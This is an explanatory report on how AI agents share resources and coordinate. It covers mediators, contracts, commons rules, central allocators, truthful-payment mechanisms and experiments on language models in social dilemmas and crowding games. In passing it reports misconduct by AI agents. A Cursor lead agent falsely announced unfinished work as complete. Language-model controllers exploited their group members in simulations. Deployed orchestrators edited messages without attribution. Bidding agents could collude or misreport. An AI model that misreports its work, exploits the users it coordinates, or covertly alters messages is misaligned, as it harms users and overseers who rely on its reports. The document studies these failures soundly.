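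Even when agents obey the signal, the outcome may be wasteful or lopsided, because a *correlated equilibrium* requires only that no agent can gain by disobeying alone. *The Price of Mediation* (2014) considers mediators that are inept or self-interested, and measures the damage they could do by comparing the worst correlated equilibrium with the worst equilibrium that agents could reach without a signal.

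### Delegating to a mediator

A mediator can solve the dilemma because it acts for the agents as well as advising them. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the theory in 2006. The mediator publishes a policy that covers every group of agents that might delegate to it.

For the common budget, the mediator can announce that it will restrain both agents if both delegate, and that if only one delegates, it will overuse the budget on that agent's behalf. Each agent now has three options.

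| | B delegates | B restrains | B overuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A restrains** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A overuses** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating too. If A acts for itself instead, it gets 1 by overusing and 0 by restraining itself. If B doesn't delegate, the mediator overuses for A, which is what A would have done anyway. Delegating is therefore never worse for A than acting for itself, and it is better when B also delegates. The same is true for B.

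This works because of what the mediator does when only one agent delegates. If it always restrained whoever delegated, and only A did, B could overuse and take 5 while A got nothing, so neither agent would risk delegating. *Mediators in position auctions* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) distinguishes mediators, which also act when only some agents delegate, from conditional contracts, which take effect only if everybody accepts.

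The mediator needs the agents' permission to act and a guarantee that it will follow its published policy. It doesn't need the power to punish anyone, and it can make its threat believable without sacrificing a delegator's interests, since overusing is the best reply to an agent that overuses. But the old outcome, in which both agents overuse, is still an equilibrium. If A is sure that B will overuse, A neither gains nor loses by delegating.

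The arrangement fails more easily in a larger group. In one of the games that Tewolde and colleagues use, three agents start with 1 point each and can put it into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. If all three contribute, each ends with 1.5. If a mediator went on contributing for two agents after the third refused, the third would end with 2, so it would refuse. To get all three to contribute, the mediator has to withdraw everyone's contribution if any agent refuses. But then if one agent crashes or its message arrives late, the other two lose their gains. A grace period would help with accidental delays, but a selfish agent could exploit it if the mediator had to commit the others' contributions before the period ended.

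Two agents may gain by leaving a mediator together even if neither would leave alone. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz studied mediators that choose routes for the agents that delegate to them. They identified a natural class of these mediators that can produce fair and efficient outcomes that no group of agents would gain by abandoning.

A mediator can also ask agents for information. Ashlagi and colleagues describe a game in which the first agent's best action depends on a fact that only the second agent knows. Their mediator asks the second agent for the fact and plays the matching actions for both. The second agent can't gain by lying, and neither agent can gain by staying out. Ashlagi and colleagues extend the idea to auctions for advertising positions beside search results, where a mediator bids for the advertisers. In many such auctions, a mediator can get advertisers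 to report honestly and have each one pay an amount equal to the loss it causes the others, without causing an honest advertiser to lose money.

This may come at the search engine's expense, at least in the short run, and Ashlagi and colleagues acknowledge that economists have already seen buyers coordinate this way in bidding rings. A mediator that helps agents share a resource could also help them collude against its seller.

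### Attaching payments to actions

Contracts change what the agents earn. Suppose A and B agree that if only one of them overuses the common budget, it must pay 3 to the other. An agent that overuses alone now keeps 2 of its 5, and the one that held back gets 3 instead of nothing.

| | B restrains | B overuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A overuses** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 3 by restraining itself and less by overusing. Any payment above 2 would have the same effect. Once the contract is in force, mutual restraint is the only equilibrium, and neither agent pays. This is a Coasean bargain made in advance. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof that payments that agents commit to unilaterally don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and in their own version the contract takes effect only if all the players accept it.

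An outsider can also offer the payment. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two users each choose whether their agents negotiate in ordinary language or structured messages. If their choices differ, each loses 2. If both choose language, the first user gets 5 and the second gets 3, and these amounts are reversed if both choose structured messages. The platform promises the first user a bonus of 6 for choosing language when the second chooses structured messages. Language is then better for the first user whatever the second does, so the second chooses it too, and the platform never pays the bonus. The platform has also decided which user gets more. Choosing the format by a shared coin toss would have given each user 4 on average.

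Someone must be able to collect the payments. Madmon and Tennenholtz consider this realistic on platforms that already charge for tokens or calls to a service, but open-source and decentralised systems often have no authority that can do it. Agents must also be able to transfer value. Extra money may not make up for a missed deadline, and a user with a small budget may be unable to sign a contract whose payments a richer user would hardly notice.

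### How language models respond

In theory, several of these devices are equally powerful. Tewolde and colleagues proved that if a game has an equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers to it, then mediators, contracts, repeated play and reputation each allow the players to reach the better payoffs in equilibrium. The new equilibrium remains one at every later stage of the game, even after an unexpected move. Repeated play and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round, and the proof for reputation requires full histories. In each case, the players follow the better plan under the threat that they will return to the old equilibrium if anyone departs from it. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but universal defection is still an equilibrium.

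To see what language models would do, Tewolde and colleagues tested six: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points, and used four social dilemmas:

- a *prisoner's dilemma*, with payoffs of 2 each for cooperating and 1 each for defecting
- the three-player *public goods* game described above
- a *traveller's dilemma*, in which two sellers do best together at a high price but each gains by slightly undercutting the other
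- a *trust game*, in which one player decides whether to invest more money and the other whether to share the returns

In repeated play, a model met the same partner each round and saw the last three rounds. In the reputation setup, it met a new partner each round. One version showed the partner's own recent games, and a fuller version also showed the games of the partner's earlier partners, and so on. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or contract, voted for every proposal it approved of, and then played under the winner. Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of models three times, which produced over 50,000 decisions. On their scale, 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 the result when everyone cooperates.

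| Device | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.227 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own history | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| Repeated play | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a device, the newer models defected nearly every time, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, often cooperated. So designers can't rely on a model to cooperate in a one-off dilemma, at least when it is told to maximise its own score.

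Contracts and mediation may have done well because they leave the models an easy final decision. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that a contract makes the new incentives explicit and a mediator reduces the choice to whether to delegate, while a model using reputation has to interpret a partner's history and guess what the partner will do. Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. Under reputation, they also cooperated more when future rounds were less likely, even though this should weaken the reason to cooperate.

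The models could often write good rules themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, delegating to the proposed mediator was an equilibrium for 80 to 89% of proposals. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. In most settings, at least one proposal won every participant's approval 70 to 90% of the time. But these games have only a few actions and list every payoff, so they avoid most of the difficulty of finding a useful social law.

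The averages also don't show who gained from the contracts. In the public goods game, where full cooperation gives each player 1.5, Qwen averaged 1.78 under contracts and Claude only 0.85, less than the 1 it would have got if nobody had contributed. Claude's results varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe it as sometimes too nice under contracts. A contract can bring a group close to its best total and still transfer much of the gain from one user to another.

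The selection scores come from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn more. It started with equal numbers of all six models and ran for 1,000 steps. Without a device, selection removed the cooperative GPT-4o and scores fell further. With repeated play, mediation or contracts, the models that cooperated reliably with one another did best, and scores rose almost to 1. This is good evidence that self-interest can sustain cooperation with a suitable device. But the models didn't learn during the simulation, so the result doesn't cover agents trained to exploit the device.

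Tewolde and colleagues also tried a *stag hunt*, a coordination problem in which both players do best by hunting together, neither gains by leaving, and a lone stag hunter goes hungry. The devices ranked in the opposite order in this game. Players averaged 4.96 and 4.89 out of 5 points with the two kinds of reputation, 4.79 with repeated play, 4.71 with mediation, 4.33 with contracts and 3.67 without a device. GPT-4o and Qwen did particularly badly with contracts. When agents need only reassurance that others will join in, a complicated device may hinder them.

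Tewolde warns against using these results to rank families of devices, because the experiment tested only one or two versions of each. The vote on proposals may have helped mediation and contracts, and reputation might improve if agents could first agree on how to judge an agent's history. Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each device, listing what it requires, what it guarantees and how it has failed in tests.

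### Writing and enforcing rules for a commons

People have been writing rules for shared resources for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared many such cases, including Swiss pastures, Spanish irrigation canals and Japanese village forests. Some of these arrangements had lasted hundreds of years without either private ownership or state control of the resource.

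Fishers at Alanya in Turkey developed one of the simplest systems. In the early 1970s, they were fighting over the best spots. After about ten years of trial and error, they settled on a list of named fishing sites, far enough apart that nets at one wouldn't block the fish from the next. Each September, the licensed fishers draw lots for their starting sites. They then move one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that. Everyone gets the good sites equally often, so fishers with faster boats gain nothing by racing to them. Enforcement takes little effort, because anyone who takes a good site out of turn will meet the fisher assigned to it that morning.

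In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allows villagers to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they can feed through the winter. The limit is easy to check and adjusts to each household's means. The official who fines offenders keeps half of each fine and so has a reason to look for violations.

Ostrom found eight principles that the long-lived systems had in common. They translate fairly directly to agents on a shared cluster.

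| Ostrom's principle | Possible version on the cluster |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries for the resource and its users | Only registered agents can submit jobs, each for a named user |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits depend on the token budget and the length of the night |
| Users can help to change the rules | The four researchers vote on how to rank types of job |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Everyone can read a log of who started and cancelled each job |
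| Penalties that start small and increase | A first breach delays a job, and repeated breaches suspend the agent |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | A named person or program rules on a disputed cancellation within minutes |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | The company doesn't override the researchers' rules without notice |
| Several layers of organisation for large systems | Each team divides its own share of a company-wide budget |

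Ostrom argues that the users of a resource should have a large part in writing its rules, since they know the resource and have to live with the result. A laboratory experiment in *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), by Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner, supports this. Volunteers drew on a common pool that they could overuse. Groups that could neither talk nor fine one another earned about a fifth of the possible gains. Groups that discussed the problem and chose their own system of fines earned about 90%, after subtracting the cost of the fines. When the experimenters imposed a system of fines on groups that couldn't talk, overuse fell, but the fines cost more than the groups gained from the restraint, leaving them with about 9% of the possible gains.

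The comparison with AI agents has limits. Ostrom's villagers knew their neighbours and expected their children to farm beside the same families. A user can replace an agent overnight or start ten copies of it, and a suspended agent may return under a new name. Penalties therefore have to fall on the user, or on an identity that is hard to replace. Ostrom also described commons that failed. At Bodrum, elsewhere on the Turkish coast, new boats kept entering the fishery, and the fishers never agreed on rules that could restrain them.

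Even the successful systems combine fixed rules with case-by-case decisions. Along the canals around Valencia in Spain, farmers normally take water in a set order, each using as much as their crops need before the next one starts. A court of elected farmers meets every week to hear disputes, and it rules on the spot. In a severe drought, the set order no longer protects the most vulnerable crops, so the farmers' elected officials increasingly decide for themselves who gets water and for how long.

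## The case for a central controller

Supporters of central control think that most shared resources usually need the kind of judgement that Valencia's officials use in a drought. Separate agents may deadlock, unknowingly run the same test twice, or start jobs early to get ahead of each other. An allocator that sees every request can give one agent all the machines it needs, run the shared test once, and ignore who asked first.

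*InconLens* (2026) describes centralised multi-agent systems as one of the most widely used designs in practice. In these systems, an orchestrator splits a user's request into tasks, assigns them to worker agents, follows their progress and changes the plan when something goes wrong. According to *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), central control gives the team a coherent plan with less communication than a decentralised design.

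### How an allocator decides

A central allocator for a shared machine works in four steps:

1. It collects requests until a deadline. Each request states how much time a job needs and what the job is worth.
2. It ranks the requests, or searches for the most valuable combination that fits the capacity.
3. It grants access, for example with a permit that expires.
4. It revokes or reassigns access when a job overruns or a more valuable one arrives.

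Suppose a test machine is free for ten hours tonight. It runs one job at a time, and jobs can't be split. Five agents ask for it in this order:

| Job | Hours | Value | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 18 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 42 | 7 |
| D | 5 | 30 | 6 |
| E | 5 | 28 | 5.6 |

First come, first served gives the night to A and B, for a total value of 26. An allocator that ranks jobs by value per hour picks C and then B, the only job that still fits, for a total of 50. *XOR Bidding and Knapsack Formulations for HPC Network Resource Allocation* (2026) uses the same ranking, which it calls value density, to share out network bandwidth. But the best combination is D and E, worth 58.

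With five jobs there are only 32 combinations to check, but each extra job doubles the number. *Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement* (2025) points out that finding the best allocation is NP-hard in many settings with several constraints. A large or fast-moving system may therefore have to settle for a good ranking of the jobs instead of the best allocation.

Now suppose D runs first, and during its run a request arrives for a five-hour job worth 50. The allocator can withdraw E's slot and raise the night's total from 58 to 80. E's user loses a promised slot, and if E had already started, its finished work might be lost too. Revocation also has to work when an agent tries to keep running. Foster recommends enforcing important limits through a small trusted program outside the agent, so that an agent whose permit has expired can't use the machine even if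 it tries.

### Getting honest requests

The values in the table are only what the agents reported. If A's agent claimed 60 instead of 18, even an allocator that checked every combination would choose A and B, and the night would be worth 26 again. If every agent exaggerates, the allocator learns nothing from the reports. Charging winners whatever they bid doesn't solve this, because agents then have a reason to understate their values.

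The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found a payment that removes both temptations. Each agent pays for the loss its presence causes the others:

payment = (the most the others could get without this agent) − (what the others get with it)

Suppose there are two one-hour slots. Agent X needs both and gets nothing from having only one. Y and Z need one each.

| Agent | Slots needed | Value | Slots received | Payment |
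|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Z | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

The controller serves Y and Z because their combined value, 14, is higher than X's 10. If Y were absent, the controller would give both slots to X, for a value of 10. With Y present, the other agents get only Z's 6, so Y pays the difference, 4. By the same calculation, Z pays 10 − 8, or 2.

Y wins the slot if it reports any value above 4, and it pays 4 no matter how high the report is. If Y reported less than 4, it would miss a slot worth 8 that it could have had for 4. If the slot were worth only 3 to Y, reporting 8 would win it at a loss of 1.

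The same reasoning works for any number of agents. An agent's gain is its own value plus the others' reported values, minus an amount that its own report can't affect. The controller picks the allocation with the highest total of reported values. An agent that reports truthfully therefore gets the controller to maximise that agent's own gain, whatever the others report. *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026) sets out the same result for a resource that can be divided into shares of any size.

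The mechanism doesn't protect against agents that lie together. Suppose the slots are worth only 3 to Y and 2 to Z, so X should have both. If Y and Z each report 10, they win, and each pays nothing because the other's false report is as high as X's true one. A single user could do the same by running two agents under different names.

Truthful reporting also stops being the best strategy if the controller uses a shortcut to choose jobs, as *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026) explains. In the ten-hour example, suppose the controller ranks jobs by value per hour but still charges these payments. D's agent gets nothing if it truthfully reports 30. If it reports 40, D moves to the top of the ranking and runs alongside E, and D's user pays 22 for a job worth 30.

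The mechanism, like a contract, works only if someone can collect the payments. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) connects this to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Without payments, if people can have any preferences over three or more outcomes, a rule can avoid ever rewarding a false report only by letting one participant dictate the result or by ruling out all but two outcomes in advance.

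Even when honest reporting is an agent's best strategy, the agent may not follow it. In the same paper, whether language models bid truthfully in a sealed auction of this kind depended on the model. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that if an agent's preferences change with its prompt, then for some prompts it does strictly better by misreporting. But a user whose needs don't change with the wording of a prompt still gains from an honest report, so the problem for that user is getting the agent to report the right number.

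### Evidence from agents with a common goal

Agents that all work on one task have no reason to exaggerate, so studying them shows what central control does when incentives aren't a problem. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In centralised teams, an orchestrator divided the task among other agents and checked what they returned. In decentralised teams, the agents debated until they agreed. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and their outputs were simply joined together. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator, but the other agents could also talk to each other.

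A version revised in 2026 covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations. Each arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, so teams had to pay for their discussions with tokens they could have spent on the task. These are the success rates on five of the sets:

| Tasks | One agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
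| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

On the sixth set, which consisted of command-line tasks, centralised teams succeeded 27.8% of the time and single agents 34.4%.

Central coordination helped most when the work divided naturally. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. But the Minecraft tasks were sequences of steps that depended on earlier ones. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see,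 so only the third agent did necessary work.

Orchestrators did catch mistakes. Centralised teams left out information they needed in 8.3% of cases, compared with 11.2% for decentralised teams and 24.1% for independent agents. Kim and colleagues also estimated from the agents' logs that the extra work caused by coordination failures was 4.4 times the single-agent level in centralised teams, 7.8 times in decentralised teams and 17.2 times among independent agents. The effect on results was much smaller, with teams' final failure rates only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's.

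The experiment doesn't support the claim that central control saves communication. Centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns of reasoning per task and decentralised teams 26.1, while a single agent needed 7.2. On average across all the tasks and types of team, using several agents instead of one made almost no difference to success.

The best-supported finding is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The strongest models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Current models are considerably better, so a team probably helps less on tasks like these now. A shared cluster, however, has several agents because it has several users, and the alternative to a team is one agent that serves them all.

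### What happened when coding agents organised themselves

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tried letting agents coordinate themselves before it put some of them in charge. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes agents of equal status that shared a file listing which agent was doing what. An agent had to lock the file before claiming a task. Agents held the lock too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the combined speed of two or three.

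Cursor then removed the locks and rejected an agent's edit only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This worked better, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for the whole project.

The next designs gave one agent authority over the others, with mixed results. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that one version had to wait for its slowest worker. In another, a single lead agent planned, assigned tasks, reviewed code, merged changes and decided when the project was finished. This agent began to stop at random, do the workers' jobs itself and announce that the work was complete when it wasn't. Lin concludes that it had too many roles at once.

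The final design has a main planner that can hand part of the project to another planner, which can divide that part further. Workers complete single tasks on their own copies of the code and report back, without talking to one another. During a week of building a web browser, this system peaked at about 1,000 saved changes an hour.

Cursor also removed an agent meant to check and merge all the workers' changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Requiring every change to be free of errors caused similar delays, so the system allows a small, steady number of errors and fixes them in a final clean-up. Cursor changed its models, prompts and designs along the way, so it is unclear how much each change helped. Its experience does suggest that a project needs agents with authority over parts of the work, and that giving one agent all the authority can be nearly as bad as giving no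 agent any.

### Bottlenecks, breakdowns and missing information

Cursor's tree of planners is the usual answer to the objection that a central controller becomes a bottleneck. Each planner has less to track, but none sees everything. Two workers sometimes edit the same file, and Lin prefers letting them resolve the conflict afterwards to preventing every clash.

A controller is also a single point of failure. If it crashes, nobody gets access. If it misjudges a request or an attacker misleads it, the mistake can affect every user. Operators can keep a backup and a simple rule to fall back on, such as equal quotas. They can also let an AI agent propose the allocation and have an ordinary program check it against fixed limits. The check catches allocations that exceed a limit, but not ones within the limits that put the wrong job first.

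Hayek's objection is harder to answer. A payment can make an agent report its value honestly, but a single number leaves out most of what the agent knows about its user. Kim and colleagues make a similar point about teams, which lose information whenever they compress what they know into messages. Agents can convey more with richer requests, such as the exclusive-or bids in *XOR Bidding and Knapsack Formulations for HPC Network Resource Allocation*, which would let Rosa's agent ask for the cluster tonight or on Friday, but not both. A controller built on a language model could also read explanations in ordinary language and ask questions. But the more it learns, the more private information it holds, and the agents must still decide what is worth telling it.

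### Controllers that serve themselves

Users may not know that a controller is shaping what their agents receive. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) reports that most deployed orchestrators filter, redistribute or edit messages without attribution. Publishing the allocation policy and a log of decisions would let users see how a controller treats them, but they may also need a way to leave.

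*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models when the threat of members leaving keeps a controller honest. Agents can act alone or join a group run by one of its members, the centre. Each group has an overhead of 1 per round, split equally among its members. Everyone except the centre also loses 0.6 per round by giving up control. A group of two is not worth joining, because the agent that joins would lose 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 per round, more than the 1 it would lose alone. In a group of three, it would lose about 0.93.

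The centre can exploit a member by taking 0.4 from it each round. Members can leave only every five rounds, and after each round there is a 99% chance of another. The centre can expect to gain about 1.96 from exploiting one member for five rounds. If the member then leaves for good, everyone else, including the centre, has to cover a larger share of the running cost. Over the rest of the game, the centre loses about 2.26 this way in a group of seven, which is more than it gained, but only 1.70 in a group of eight, where exploitation leaves it better off.

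As a group grows, joining becomes more attractive but each member matters less to the centre. With these numbers, thirty agents who all want to delegate and be safe from exploitation need five to ten groups. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this polycentric governance, in which several independent centres share authority. The limit of seven members per group assumes that departing members aren't replaced and that nothing else, such as an audit or a legal penalty, restrains the centre.

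Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran ten simulations, each with thirty agents built on GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model. Each simulation lasted twenty periods of five rounds. Five of the simulations began with one centre in charge of everyone, and the other five began with every agent independent. Exploited members always found out and had to leave at the end of the period, but they could often rejoin later.

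| Outcome | Began with one centre | Began independent |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of three to seven | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Rounds in which a member was exploited, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains from delegation | 104.4% | 91.9% |

A share above 100% means that the other members, taken together, would have been better off alone. Groups repeatedly grew, exploited their members, broke up and formed again. Some reached fourteen agents.

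GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, also made the centre's choice in 1,988 of the same situations. It began exploiting new members in 41.8% of them, while Luna did so in 31.8%. When only Sol chose to exploit them, Luna's written explanations emphasised what the centre would later lose if members left, while Sol more often wrote that replacements would arrive. Replacements often did arrive, so the threat of leaving was weaker in the simulations than in the theory.

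The game rewarded central controllers directly for exploiting users, so it can't show how often a controller told to serve everyone would abuse its position. It does show that a choice of controllers isn't enough to protect users if each controller can easily replace the users it loses.

### Who can appoint a controller

Whether central control is possible depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, distinguishes three cases.

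| Case | Who sets the rules | What a controller can do |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation runs every agent | Grant, limit or revoke any agent's access |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept a common framework | Use the powers that the framework gives it |
| Open environments | Nobody has authority over all the agents | Control only its own organisation's agents |

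Under singular governance, a company can appoint a controller. But the case for one is weaker if an agent that looks internal is dealing with an outsider's agent. A customer-service system built for people, for example, is no longer under singular governance when a customer sends an agent instead. One company can also contain several authorities, since Reid and colleagues count a division or even a team as a separate organisation if it governs its own agents. The four researchers on the overnight cluster may have the same employer and still need to agree on who can cancel whose jobs.

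Reid and colleagues treat the overuse of shared resources mainly as a problem for federated governance. They don't expect voluntary restraint to last, so they want the governance framework to limit use through prices, quotas, rationing or automatic cut-offs when total use gets too high. Participants can agree on these controls together, or a platform can make them a condition of entry.

In open environments, no such framework binds everyone. Organisations can cap what their own agents spend and join voluntary systems for checking other agents' identities and records, but they can't make outsiders take part. Without reliable identities, a controller can't tell how many users are asking for a share. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. If a controller gave every agent there an equal share, the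 owners who had registered the most agents would get the most.

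## Can similar agents anticipate one another?

Where nobody can appoint a controller, agents may have to rely on what they can infer about one another. Supporters of negotiation count such inference as one of its strengths, since an agent that predicts the others correctly can step aside without a message or a rule. Supporters of rules doubt that this works when agents act simultaneously, because each agent then has to predict choices that depend on other agents' predictions. A theorem from 1981 supports this doubt, and it applies most directly to agents that run on the same model.

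### Five philosophers and five forks

In 1965, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described a problem now known as the dining philosophers. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. To eat, a philosopher needs the forks on both sides, but can pick up only one at a time and can't take a fork that a neighbour is holding. If all five pick up their left forks together, they are deadlocked, each waiting for a neighbour to finish.

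Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved that identical philosophers can't be sure of avoiding this if they all follow the same fixed program. This holds if they start in the same state, don't talk to one another and have no central scheduler. In the proof, the philosophers take turns around the table, each taking one small step per round. If all five start a round in the same state, they all take the same step and end the round in the same state. When one picks up or puts down a left fork, the others do the same. No one ever eats, because a philosopher can hold two forks only while a neighbour holds fewer, and they all hold the same number at the end of every round.

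Better prediction doesn't remove the problem. A philosopher about to take the left fork may foresee that the others will do the same, and decide to wait. But the others reason the same way, so all five wait while all five forks are free. *Theory of Scene*, a 2026 study of language-model agents, similarly reports that an agent predicting an identical agent reproduces its own uncertainty about which of several equally attractive targets to choose. The agents did better when they took their roles from differences already present in the scene.

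Lehmann and Rabin's solution is to toss coins. A hungry philosopher picks a side at random, waits for the fork on that side and lifts it. If the other fork is free, the philosopher eats. If not, the philosopher puts the first fork down and tosses again. Lehmann and Rabin proved that the chance of a permanent deadlock is zero, even if an adversary chooses who acts next after seeing every past toss. An individual philosopher may still starve, because the guarantee covers only the group. The guarantee also depends on the philosophers sitting at a round table. Herescu and Palamidessi (2001), in *On the generalized dining philosophers problem*, showed that the method fails when philosophers and forks can connect in any pattern, and proposed random priorities instead.

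Agents can coordinate more quickly if they can exchange messages. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a game in which players are rewarded only if they all choose different actions. They can solve it by moving one after another, but the number of rounds grows with the group. One round of messages is enough, provided that the messages contain something random. Each player sends the others a random string of bits, and unless two strings match, everyone can sort the strings and take the action that matches their place in the list.

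### When everyone has the same forecast

Agents can also fail by trusting the same prediction. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1994) imagines 100 people who each decide, every week, whether to spend an evening at El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come, and they know only how many came in past weeks. If everyone used the same forecast, all 100 would go when it predicted a quiet night and nobody would go when it predicted a crowd, so the forecast would be wrong either way, however good the data behind it. Similarly, if a cluster's dashboard predicted spare capacity at two in the morning and every agent moved its jobs to that hour, the prediction could turn out wrong.

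Arthur then simulated people who each had a different, random handful of simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and followed whichever had been most accurate. Attendance kept going up and down but averaged 60. When too many people expected a crowd, few came, and rules that had predicted a low turnout gained followers. This correction depends on people having different rules. If everyone had the same rules and the same records, they would all make the same forecast, and the bar would be either packed or empty every week.

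In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested how agents respond to a shared forecast. Every day, 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads. A trip took just over 20 minutes on an almost empty road, 60 if the agents split evenly, and 100 if they all took the same road. When the agents got a tip naming the road that had been quieter the day before, they averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added one sentence warning that many drivers would see the tip and switch.

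With the warning, about 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. An agent on a road with 46 others could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone, but hardly any did, even after 100 rounds of long trips. Groups of 20 people who got the same tip and warning averaged about 62 minutes, the same as if they had chosen by tossing coins. Some people usually took the tip and others usually avoided it, whereas in agent groups of that size, 98 of 100 agents almost never took it.

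The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning added only three to five minutes for the Claude and Gemini models, and GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 to 75 minutes with reasoning switched on. But copies of GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road at the default reasoning setting when given only the tip. Reasoning about the others doesn't reliably prevent crowding, because it can lead every copy to the same conclusion.

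Giving agents different information reduced their average travel time. In groups of 20, agents that saw only the previous day's travel times averaged 71 minutes. Warning five of them cut the average to 65, because those five avoided the quieter road and so offset the others' tendency to rush to it. Warning all 20 raised the average to 95. People also learned to exploit agents that behaved alike. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided, and averaged 44 minutes while the agents averaged 80.

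### Choosing the same thing or different things

Similar agents have an advantage when they need to make the same choice. Two people who lose each other in Paris may both go to the Eiffel Tower, because it stands out. Such an option is called a *focal point*. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies how language models use focal points to coordinate without exchanging messages.

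In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared 16 language models with people. They asked open questions, such as naming a city, and rewarded pairs for giving either the same answer or different ones. When rewarded for matching, two copies of a model agreed 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When rewarded for differing, the copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people.

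By chance alone, differing should be far easier than matching, since two players who pick at random from ten options match one time in ten. The models often explained correctly that they should choose something obscure, but this didn't help when two copies settled on the same obscure answer. Models did better at differing when they wrote a long list and picked from it at random, and when a higher temperature setting made their output more varied. Pairs of different models also clashed less than pairs of copies. However, variety made matching harder, so no single setting is best for both tasks.

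The strongest models may be able to choose different actions without such help, at least in pairs. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play single-round games without messages, after telling them that their partners ran the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst equilibrium in which identical players follow the same strategy. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four of seven types of two-player game, including the type that rewards players for choosing different actions, in which several small open models scored below −0.5.

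It isn't clear how two copies of a strong model managed to choose differently. Sinishaw and colleagues queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, and that label alone could break the tie if the copies saw it. The researchers didn't test the strongest models in larger groups because of the cost. Most of the small models did worse than the equilibrium in games with four to six agents and three actions.

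Agents can coordinate worse when they know their partner is identical. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found this in a cooperative game that required a shared convention, when the prompt told agents they were playing a copy of themselves. Each agent described the convention it had chosen as the natural one, but copies didn't reliably choose the same one.

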